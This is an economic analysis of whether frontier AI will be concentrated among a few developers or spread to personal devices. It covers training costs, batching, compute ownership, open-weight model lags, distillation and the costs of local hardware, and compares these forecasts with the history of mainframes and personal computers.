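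Leaders of AI developers tend to predict costs and capabilities, and leave others to work out how many companies can survive. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, projected in April 2024 that training a frontier model would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. In a September 2026 essay, OpenAI argued that customers spend more as models become more capable, which would help pay for such training.

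The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). It also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts are about AI's capabilities, and they imply fewer developers only if AI speeds up the leader's research more than its rivals'.

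None of these forecasts would be easy to check. It would be easier to check a forecast that, at the end of 2030, no more than three companies will have trained a model as good as the best one from six months earlier.

### The fixed cost of training

Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into three. Training the model is a large fixed cost, adapting it to a particular use is a smaller one, and answering each request costs very little. One model can also write code, plan holidays and check contracts, so the developer can spread the cost of training over customers in many industries. If we leave out the cost of adapting the model, the average cost of a request is

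F/q + c

where F is the cost of training, q is the number of requests the model answers before a better one replaces it, and c is the cost of answering one request. Suppose F is $3 billion and c is half a cent.

| Requests | Training cost per request | Cost of answering | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 3 cents | 0.5 cents | 3.5 cents |
| 1 trillion | 0.3 cents | 0.5 cents | 0.8 cents |
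| 10 trillion | 0.03 cents | 0.5 cents | 0.53 cents |

At a price of 1 cent per request, a developer with a trillion requests makes a profit, while one with 100 billion loses 2.5 cents on each. But growing from one trillion requests to ten trillion cuts the average cost by only about a third. Past a certain size, a developer gains little from growing further, whereas the formula for Grosch's law sets no limit on the gains from size.

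According to *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a developer will train a model only if the margin on each use, multiplied by expected lifetime use, covers the cost of training. Later use counts for less because the developer has to wait for the money. In the example, each request is priced at 1 cent and contributes half a cent toward training, so a developer that spends $3 billion on training needs 600 billion requests to break even. A market of 3 trillion requests could then support at most five such developers. If training cost $9 billion, each would need 1.8 trillion requests, and the same market could support only one. If the market also tripled, it could again support five.

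So we need to know whether training costs or the market will grow faster. Korinek and Vipra thought this was unclear in 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year since 2020. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites this estimate and notes that on the same trend, large runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing by a factor of eight a year. By this rough measure the market has kept up with training costs, and there may be room for more developers now than in 2023.

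The comparison is imperfect because Todd's figures leave out Google's Gemini and show revenue rather than margin, while the cost of the final run leaves out salaries and all the earlier experiments. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research and training, and the final runs were only part of that. The difference in definitions may explain why Amodei's projection looks so high. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that training a 2026 frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

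Training costs also cannot keep growing this fast. Korinek and Vipra wrote that simple extrapolation could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. They put the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 at $130 million, and spending had been growing by a factor of about 3.1 a year. At that rate, the cost would reach about $350 billion in 2030 and pass $1 trillion in 2031. As they point out, no industry can outgrow the whole economy forever. Once training costs level off, a market that is still growing can support more developers each year.

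### Serving many users together

A large developer may also have a lower c. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. But once it has read them, it can use them to produce a token for each of many users. Engineers call this batching, though it has little in common with the batch processing of the 1960s.

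Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and takes up 100 gigabytes, and a chip can read 4,000 gigabytes a second. Reading the whole model takes a fortieth of a second and yields one token per user, so a single user gets 40 tokens a second, or 144,000 an hour. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, a million tokens cost about $21. With 50 users at once, the chip produces up to 7.2 million tokens an hour, and a million cost about 42 cents.

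The saving has a limit, because each user's conversation also takes up memory, and with enough users the arithmetic becomes the slower step. A chip might reach that point with a few hundred users. The largest models run on many chips and need more users to keep them all busy, but a company with a few million customers can probably keep them busy nearly as well as one with a billion. Batching is therefore a good reason to run AI in data centers instead of on each person's own computer, where there is only one user, but a much weaker reason to expect only two or three companies to run it.

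### Chips and electricity

A few companies already own most of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent early in 2024. Companies in China together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

Of the three leading developers, only Google is on that list. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Google and Amazon. OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power is also small for such a well-known company. Epoch AI measures computing power in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, when they drew about as much electricity as 1.5 million American homes. Epoch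 AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at about 20 million in May 2026 and predicts that OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares will grow quickly.

Large buyers have an advantage while chips and electricity are scarce. A chip maker with more orders than it can fill will usually favor customers who commit years ahead to buying billions of dollars' worth of chips. Power companies can take years to connect a large site, so a developer that reserved its electricity in 2024 can expand sooner than one that applies now. The shortage may be getting worse, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Korinek and Vipra also note that researchers prefer employers who can give them enough computing power, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them.

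But the companies that sell computing power have little reason to want a single customer. If only one developer were left, it could bargain down the price of chips and data centers. Google has invested in Anthropic even though the two compete. Exclusive arrangements also haven't lasted. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft could "strangle" OpenAI because it was OpenAI's only cloud provider, but OpenAI has since found others.

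### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead in AI might also widen by itself, because a developer with better models can use them to write code and run experiments, and so build the next model sooner. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. They think the leader could keep pulling ahead and end up with a monopoly if further progress doesn't become too difficult too quickly.

Suppose the leader is three months ahead of a rival, and AI makes the leader's research twice as fast but the rival's only 1.5 times as fast. In a year the leader does what used to take 24 months and the rival does what used to take 18, so the lead grows from three months of progress at the old rate to nine, which the rival would need six months to cover. If the rival's research also doubles in speed, the lead stays at three months of progress, which the rival can cover in six weeks. AI research assistants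 therefore widen a lead only if they speed up the leader's research more than its rivals'.

There is good evidence that research is speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4 percent, even in their most aggressive forecast.

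OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how well the company's AI agents do research tasks (reported in EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 percent to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI says humans are still central to its research (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

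This help is also expensive. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. At that rate, one researcher would use $5.75 million worth over 250 working days, which few universities or small companies could afford. The leading developers also have stronger models than the ones they sell, so their researchers can work with a new model before anyone else.

Yet OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, and both report that AI is speeding up their work. Their figures suggest that both may be pulling away from smaller developers but don't show either pulling away from the other. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubts that using AI to improve AI will lead to a sudden takeoff.

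A lead built on research can also shrink if competitors learn what the leader knows. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Staff who change jobs take some of this knowledge with them, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the methods for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

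### Rivals and falling prices

So far no developer has kept a large lead for long. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly the best model. Just over a year later, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a popular ranking based on users' preferences. By the same ranking, OpenAI's newest model had only a 57.7 percent chance of beating the fourth-placed one in a single comparison. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market.

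OpenAI has also lost its lead in revenue. At the end of 2023, its products and the Microsoft products built on its models had 69 percent of the market for AI that generates text and images. Anthropic was too small to have its own entry in those figures. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. The true gap is probably smaller, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

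Prices have fallen quickly too. In the 20 months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92 percent while improving its models. On average, the cost halved every five or six months. A model that was the best in January may therefore be worth much less by summer, because customers can get the same quality elsewhere for half the price.

This reduces both q and the margin in the formula. The developer that needed 600 billion requests to recover $3 billion needs 25 billion a month if it can sell its model at 1 cent for two years, but 100 billion a month if it has only six months. If competition also pushes the price down to 0.6 cents, each request contributes only a tenth of a cent, and the developer needs 500 billion a month. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that each extra dollar of training was already buying less of an advantage over freely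 available models.

Falling prices can cause concentration, even though they may look like evidence against it. They make it easier to offer last year's capability but harder to make money at the frontier. A company that can afford to train one model but not its successor falls behind the frontier within months.

### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's revenue rose about 50 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching $10 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company was still far from profitable. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion in stock given to employees, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

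The loss fell from about $1.50 to $1.09 for each dollar of revenue. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion while costs, excluding the stock, rose by $4.1 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about $1.24 of extra cost. If that continued, the loss per dollar of revenue would keep falling toward 24 cents, but the company would never break even.

However, a developer can lose money overall even if every model it trains is profitable. Suppose it spends $1 billion training a model one year and earns $2 billion from it the next, after the cost of answering requests. If it also spends $3.5 billion training a successor in that second year, it loses $1.5 billion that year. The company would make a profit as soon as it stopped increasing its spending on training, as long as customers stayed. OpenAI's total loss doesn't show whether it is in this position or is charging too little. Landymore (2026),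 in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, expects investors to start asking hard questions if developers like OpenAI can't find a way to make money.

### One firm, a few, or a shake-out

If rival models were identical, competition would push the price down to the cost of answering requests, and no developer would recover the cost of training. Only one developer could then survive in the long run, because a second would know that its entry would eliminate the profit it hoped to earn. Korinek and Vipra thought the market of 2024 was close to this, with prices that barely covered the cost of answering requests. But real models differ, and customers who prefer one company's model for programming and another's for writing may pay a little extra for each. That can be enough to support several developers.

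Market size also matters. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two developers that first choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. If the market is too small to support both, one has a monopoly. In a larger market both can survive, but each gains less from improving its model because they share the customers.

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many platform companies lost money for years, until most gave up and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Economies of scale, customers' habits and the data that users generated all helped cause this. AI has all three to some degree. But social networks also became more useful as more people joined, while someone who uses a chatbot gains little when a neighbor starts using it. Extra data may not protect the leader either, if each additional piece improves a model less than the one before.

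The industry has already consolidated a little. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing was an important reason for these deals.

The economics so far favor a few frontier developers over a single one. Revenue has grown about as fast as training costs, several companies have caught up with each leader, and data center owners have reasons to support more than one customer. A monopoly would probably require AI research assistants that help the leader much more than anyone else, and nobody has yet shown that they do. A shake-out is more likely than a monopoly. It could start if revenue growth slows while each new model still costs several times as much as the last, because unprofitable companies depend on investors who expect that growth to continue.

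A company could survive a shake-out without having the best models. Google can pay for training out of its advertising profits, and it designs its own AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and OpenAI needs outside money to cover its losses. But if either failed, the owners of the data centers it used would have to find new tenants, probably at lower rents. This would make it cheaper for another developer to enter the market, at least until the chips were out of date.

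## The case that AI will spread as personal computers did

Some forecasters compare today's large models to mainframes. They expect much of AI to move out of data centers and onto people's desks and into their pockets, as computers did.

### The mainframe comparison

In *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, written for the Brookings Institution, Ahn (2026) argues that AI will spread as personal computers did. Training a large model takes vast data sets, special chips and a carefully managed data center, so AI development has been centralized, as computing was in the mainframe era. But many phones and laptops now contain chips designed to run AI models, and small models are getting better. Ahn expects people to use "personal AI" that runs on their own devices and learns their habits from data that never leaves the device. It would protect their privacy, respond faster and work without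 an internet connection. Ahn argues that it would also make AI more varied, reducing the risk that investment firms all use the same central model and a shared blind spot destabilizes the market.

Ahn doesn't expect anyone to train a large model on a laptop, and thinks the most advanced models will still come from data centers. The forecast is therefore about where inference happens and who owns the machines, and Ahn gives no date for it.

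Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar comparison in a June 2025 talk, saying that AI was roughly where computing had been in the 1960s. Large models are expensive to run, so they run in the cloud, and people share them over a network as they once did time-sharing computers. In his view, the equivalent of the personal computer hadn't arrived because it didn't yet make economic sense.

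Time-sharing is a good comparison, but sharing an AI chip saves money for a different reason. Time-sharing relied on users' pauses, so someone who kept a 1960s computer busy all day gained little from it. Batching many users' requests on one AI chip saves money even for someone who keeps a model busy all day. Cheaper chips would reduce the dollar savings but wouldn't eliminate them.

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured how large the advantage is. A data center chip delivered 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy when it handled 64 requests at once as when it handled them one at a time. Yet they make the best argument for personal AI. Personal computers took over much of the mainframe's work without ever being as powerful, because they only had to become good enough for what their users needed. By this reasoning, it hardly matters that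 a laptop can't run the best model if it can run one that does the job.

### Networks of models

The AI researcher Trask goes further in *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*, arguing that no single developer can win back the lead from a network that combines many models. Different models make different mistakes, so a system that combines their answers can beat each of them, and when a developer releases a stronger model, the network adds it. Trask combined several leading models on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and reports a score in the low 50s. Others had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable for about half the price by combining cheaper models. The early internet grew the same way, by linking mainframes.

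The argument depends on how similar the models are. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is then right 78 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70 percent of the time, the same as one model alone.

Whether a majority vote beats the best model also depends on how accurate each model is. If one of the three is right 90 percent of the time and the other two 70 percent, the majority is right 87 percent of the time, which is worse than the best model alone. Giving better models more weight, as Trask recommends, can't improve on the best model in this case. When the two weaker models agree with each other, the odds that they are right are about 5.4 to 1 on their evidence alone, compared with 9 to 1 for the strong model, so the best policy is always to follow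 the strong model. A network therefore beats its best member when several models are about equally good, as they have been lately, but a developer with a large enough lead could ignore the network.

Trask concedes that the combinations that matched Fable mostly used closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. They paired OpenAI's GPT with Anthropic's Opus, and one paired Opus with itself, so a single developer can use the same method on its own models. A reader also asked what would happen if the closed developers prohibited customers from blending their models with others. Trask expected open-weight models to make the combinations cheaper still, but the published results are better evidence that a few developers will compete with each other than that they will lose their lead.

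### How far behind open-weight models are

People can run AI on their own machines only if someone publishes the weights of models worth running. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

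Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. The gap grew to 93 days because no better open-weight model came out in the next 29. Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day and drops when someone releases a better open-weight model, so it depends heavily on the date of measurement. The size of the leader's advantage doesn't affect it. Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi by 368 points to 337, but Kimi would still have been 93 days behind if Fable 5.2 had scored 500.

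The gap at release hasn't clearly shrunk. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a separate index of cybersecurity tests. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, so in mid-October GLM-5.3 was about six to seven months behind closed models. Epoch AI warns that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Because the scores are so close, a small error could move the estimate by a month or more.

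Two government bodies tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

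### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference comes from which ability is tested. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability in early 2026, but its *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

A model's rank can depend on which index of general ability is used. On the index Raschka used, Kimi drew level with Claude Fable 5.1. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports results from another index by the same company. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 points on it, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58.

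A more worrying difference is that open models lag further behind on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune a model to do well on a well-known test. If open-weight developers do this more than developers of closed models, the private tests are the better guide. A trial by Epoch AI also suggests that the public tests understate the gap. It gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its staff do, and the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

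Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. It doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models, so if both trends continued, the gap would close in about eleven months. Mozilla campaigns for open software and has an interest in this result, and trends fitted to a few models can change quickly. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, instead forecasts "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

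All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, an open-weight model that looks three months behind is six months behind what the company has.

How much a lag matters depends on the use. Last spring's best model is probably fine for summarizing a meeting. The lag matters more to a bank defending itself against attackers who have this month's best model. But a model that is months behind can still be powerful. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

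### What runs on a personal computer

The leading open-weight models are far too big to run on a laptop, so personal AI depends on smaller ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared models that fit on a single high-end gaming chip costing under $2,500 with the best models of any size. On four measures, including two sets of exam questions and a ranking by users, the small models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. LG's EXAONE 4.0 scored 74 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, about the same as OpenAI's o1 seven months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored 87 percent. Epoch AI thought the real gap might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

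*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compared open-weight models on nearly constant hardware. From May 2024 to May 2026, the most expensive MacBook Pro always came with 128 gigabytes of memory. Over that period, the top score on a general index among open-weight models that it could run at a usable speed rose from 10 to 47. Another model, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 46 and took up only 15 gigabytes. These scores are for the full models running on servers. The compressed versions that fit on a laptop usually score one to three points lower, and sometimes slightly lower than that.

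Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the largest test. They gave about a million questions to more than 20 models they considered small enough to run on personal hardware. Half the questions came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and another AI model judged whether the small model's answers to these were at least as good as those of Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. Most of the rest were reasoning problems with known answers. The best small model of 2023 succeeded on 23 percent of the questions, and the best of 2025 on 71 percent.

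Their headline figure is higher, at 88.7 percent, but it counts a question as answered if any of the small models got it right. To match that, a user would have to know in advance which model to ask. One set of questions had ten answer choices each, so at least one of twenty models guessing at random would be right 88 percent of the time. The 71 percent is a better estimate of what one person with one model would get. It comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which needs a machine with about 128 gigabytes of memory.

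The questions were also easier than much of what people now use AI for. Each was a single exchange, whereas an agent writing software may work for hours and make hundreds of decisions that depend on each other. Success also varied by subject, falling to about 60 percent in architecture and engineering even with the best small model chosen for each question.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues propose doing only some of the work locally. In a simulation of 80 million questions a day, they sent the easier ones to small models on personal hardware and the rest to a large model in a data center. If the system chose the right model 80 percent of the time, it cost 59 percent less than sending every question to the large model. This resembles the arrangement envisioned in the 1965 RAND paper, in which small personal machines use a large central one for short bursts.

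### The memory a large model needs

Memory is the main reason a laptop can't run the largest models. The space a model takes up, in bytes, is

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often use 16 bits for each parameter, but users can compress a model to 4 bits with a modest loss of quality. A model with a trillion parameters then needs

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500,000,000,000 bytes, or 500 gigabytes

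An ordinary laptop has perhaps 16 gigabytes of memory, so the model would fill 31 of them. The table applies the formula to models of different sizes.

| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Fits in 16 GB? | Fits in 128 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | Yes | Yes |
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | Barely | Yes |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | No | Yes |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | No | No |
| 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | No | No |

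Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the last row, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Just holding it in memory would take twelve of the most expensive MacBooks. The operating system and the text of each conversation also use memory, so the practical limits are tighter than the table suggests.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses 55 billion per token, which take up 27.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. This makes the model faster, but the computer still has to keep the rest available because the next token may need different ones. A laptop that read the parameters from its disk at 5 gigabytes a second would take about 5.5 seconds per token, or nearly half an hour for a 300-token answer.

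Laptop memory would have to double five times to hold a trillion-parameter model, and the current shortage is making memory more expensive. But small models could also keep improving. AI Engineer (2026) reports a forecast by Ahmad Osman that by late 2027 a gaming chip with 32 gigabytes of memory will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. Unlike most forecasts on either side, this one specifies a date, a level of ability and a machine, so anyone can check it. Even if it comes true, closed models will by then have had about 18 more months to improve.

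### Renting or buying

Buying a better laptop to run a model may not be worth the money. Suppose a laptop with enough memory for a good model costs $3,000 more than an ordinary one. Moonshot charges $10 per million tokens of output from Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Willison. Someone who generated a million tokens a month, enough to fill several novels, would save $120 a year by using the laptop instead, and would need 25 years to recover the $3,000.

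A person who generated 20 million tokens a month would recover it in 15 months. But at 20 tokens a second, the laptop would have to run for more than nine hours every day, and its answers would be worse than Kimi's. A fairer comparison would use the price of renting the same small model from a data center. That price would be lower than Kimi's, so the laptop would take longer to pay for itself.

By contrast, an office that bought a personal computer around 1980 instead of paying for time-sharing could recover the price in months. For most people today, the better reasons for running AI locally are the ones Ahn gives, such as privacy and offline use. But people who already own the hardware, such as a powerful laptop bought for editing video, can run a model on it for little more than the cost of the electricity.

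### Who supplies the open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights can decentralize AI even if the model doesn't run on personal computers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company could let other organizations run K3 on their own machines by releasing the weights. A customer can then change hosts and keep the same model, which IBM's mainframe customers couldn't do.

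The supply of good open-weight models is still fairly concentrated, because training one has a large fixed cost. The best ones come from big technology companies, such as Amazon and Alibaba, and from well-funded startups, such as Moonshot and Z.ai. Some of the best small ones come from OpenAI and Google, which also sell closed models. More companies supply good open models than supply the leading closed models, but Interconnects describes the adoption of open models as "brutally concentrated".

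Users also depend on these companies for the next model. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open-weight releases included full information about its training data. Without that information, outsiders can run or modify a model but can't easily reproduce it. If the company stops publishing, its old models keep working but slowly become obsolete. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) therefore treats the future of open models as a question of economics more than of ability. A company that gives away its weights still has to earn enough to train the next model while other companies compete to host the one it has already released.

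### Distillation

Some open-weight models may also depend on closed ones. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, for example by asking the stronger model a million questions and training the new one to give similar answers. This is often much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers independently. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models.

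In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

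Nobody outside these companies can say how much distillation has helped them. Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, so it is surprising that the best of them is ahead of Amazon. Distillation could explain this, but so could better training methods. Kimi's high scores on some tests don't rule out distillation, because a model trained on the outputs of several others can beat each of them on particular tasks.

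If distillation is the main reason open-weight models stay close to closed ones, they will probably remain behind, since their developers can't copy a model until they have access to it. Closed developers could then widen the gap by limiting access to their best models or delaying their release. But they would lose sales, and any customer with access could still collect outputs and pass them on. If distillation is only one factor, restrictions might delay open-weight developers by a few months. The next few releases after any serious restriction would give some evidence about which is true.

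## Which of the old errors the AI forecasts repeat

The people who expected computing to stay centralized made five main mistakes. They treated demand for computing as fixed, assumed a cost rule would still hold after the technology changed, ignored the drawbacks of sharing a machine, overlooked buyers whom the big companies didn't serve, and counted the wrong thing. The table shows whether people repeat these mistakes when they predict that a few developers will train the best AI models, or that most AI will run on people's own devices.

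| Old error | A few developers at the frontier | AI on personal devices |
|---|---|---|
| Treating demand as fixed | Avoided | Repeated |
| Extending a cost rule too far | Undecided | Undecided |
| Ignoring the costs of sharing | Partly repeated | Avoided |
| Overlooking unserved buyers | Undecided | Avoided |
| Counting the wrong thing | Often repeated | Often repeated |

### Demand and cost rules

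Darwin and Womersley thought people would want about as much arithmetic as before, even once it became cheap. Forecasters who expect few frontier AI developers mostly avoid this mistake. Korinek and Vipra allowed that a fast-growing market might support more firms. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If demand had been fixed, spending on AI would have collapsed, but the leading developers' revenue more than tripled in 2024.

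The mistake of judging future demand by current use is more common among people who expect AI to move onto personal devices. They argue that small models will soon be good enough for most of what people ask. That may be true of what people ask now, but people give better models harder work. In 2023 hardly anyone asked a model to spend a day writing software, so a survey of requests that year would have shown almost no demand for it, just as a survey in 1946 would have shown almost no demand for inverting large matrices. But some needs stop growing. Someone who wants a menu translated would gain little from a better model, and such jobs could well move to phones.

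AI's closest counterpart to Grosch's law is its scaling laws, which relate the computing used in training to the quality of the model. But each doubling of computing improves the model less than the last, so a developer doesn't get more quality per dollar by training a bigger model. The case for concentration is that developers can reach some capabilities only with a very large budget. Cheap chips can't undermine this case as the microprocessor undermined Grosch's law, because the leading developers can buy the same chips in larger numbers. The case could be undermined if a training method gained little from extra computing or if customers stopped paying for improvements.

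Neither has happened yet. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that progress at the frontier has come mainly from more training compute. But Knight's data also supported Grosch's law in 1966, five years before the first microprocessor. People who predict that AI will run on personal devices are also extending a trend, because they expect small models to keep improving as fast as they have recently. Their forecast depends on memory prices and on how much of that improvement comes from distillation.

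### Sharing and unserved buyers

Telephone bills no longer make sharing a computer expensive, but customers still depend on the supplier. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreigner, even one inside the United States, access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all its customers. The shutdown would not have affected a company running a downloaded model on its own servers.

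People who predict concentration rarely account for the risk of being cut off like this, or for the privacy and offline use that Ahn wants from local models. But for most people, a laptop bought to run AI would take years to pay for itself, so the drawbacks of sharing still seem too small to make most customers leave.

IBM's prices had left hobbyists and office managers without computers of their own, so newcomers could sell to them without competing with IBM. AI developers have left fewer such openings, because anyone with a phone can use a leading chatbot free or for a small monthly fee. But developers of closed models may neglect less common languages and specialized professional work, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). *The Open-Weight Paradox* identifies another opening in countries without AI chips, where organizations can download small models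 and adapt them to run on ordinary servers.

It isn't clear that people who download free model weights could support a serious challenger to the established AI companies, because they pay nothing. The Altair's buyers paid for their machines, and early personal computer companies could spend that money on building better ones. If a developer of free models instead earns its money by running them for customers, it competes directly with the established companies.

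### What people count

Counting the developers at the frontier and concluding that the same companies will run most AI repeats the mistake of looking only at mainframe spending in 1977. Counting downloadable models can be just as misleading, because many people who can download a model can't run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). At $3 an hour per chip, that would cost $192 an hour, or about $1.7 million a year. A small hospital might be able to store the model on a few disks but not afford to run it.

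*Who Does Withholding Delay?* suggests recording four dates for each model: when the developer announces it, when the developer offers it on its own service, when the weights come out, and when a particular kind of user can run it. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online the day it announced the model and released the weights eleven days later. The hospital may not be able to run it for years.

Regulators can make a similar mistake if they judge a model's danger only by the amount of computing used to train it. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, many of which can run on cheap hardware, are quickly gaining abilities found in larger ones. A rule that covers only the largest training runs would miss these models.

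### Wider access and a lasting lead

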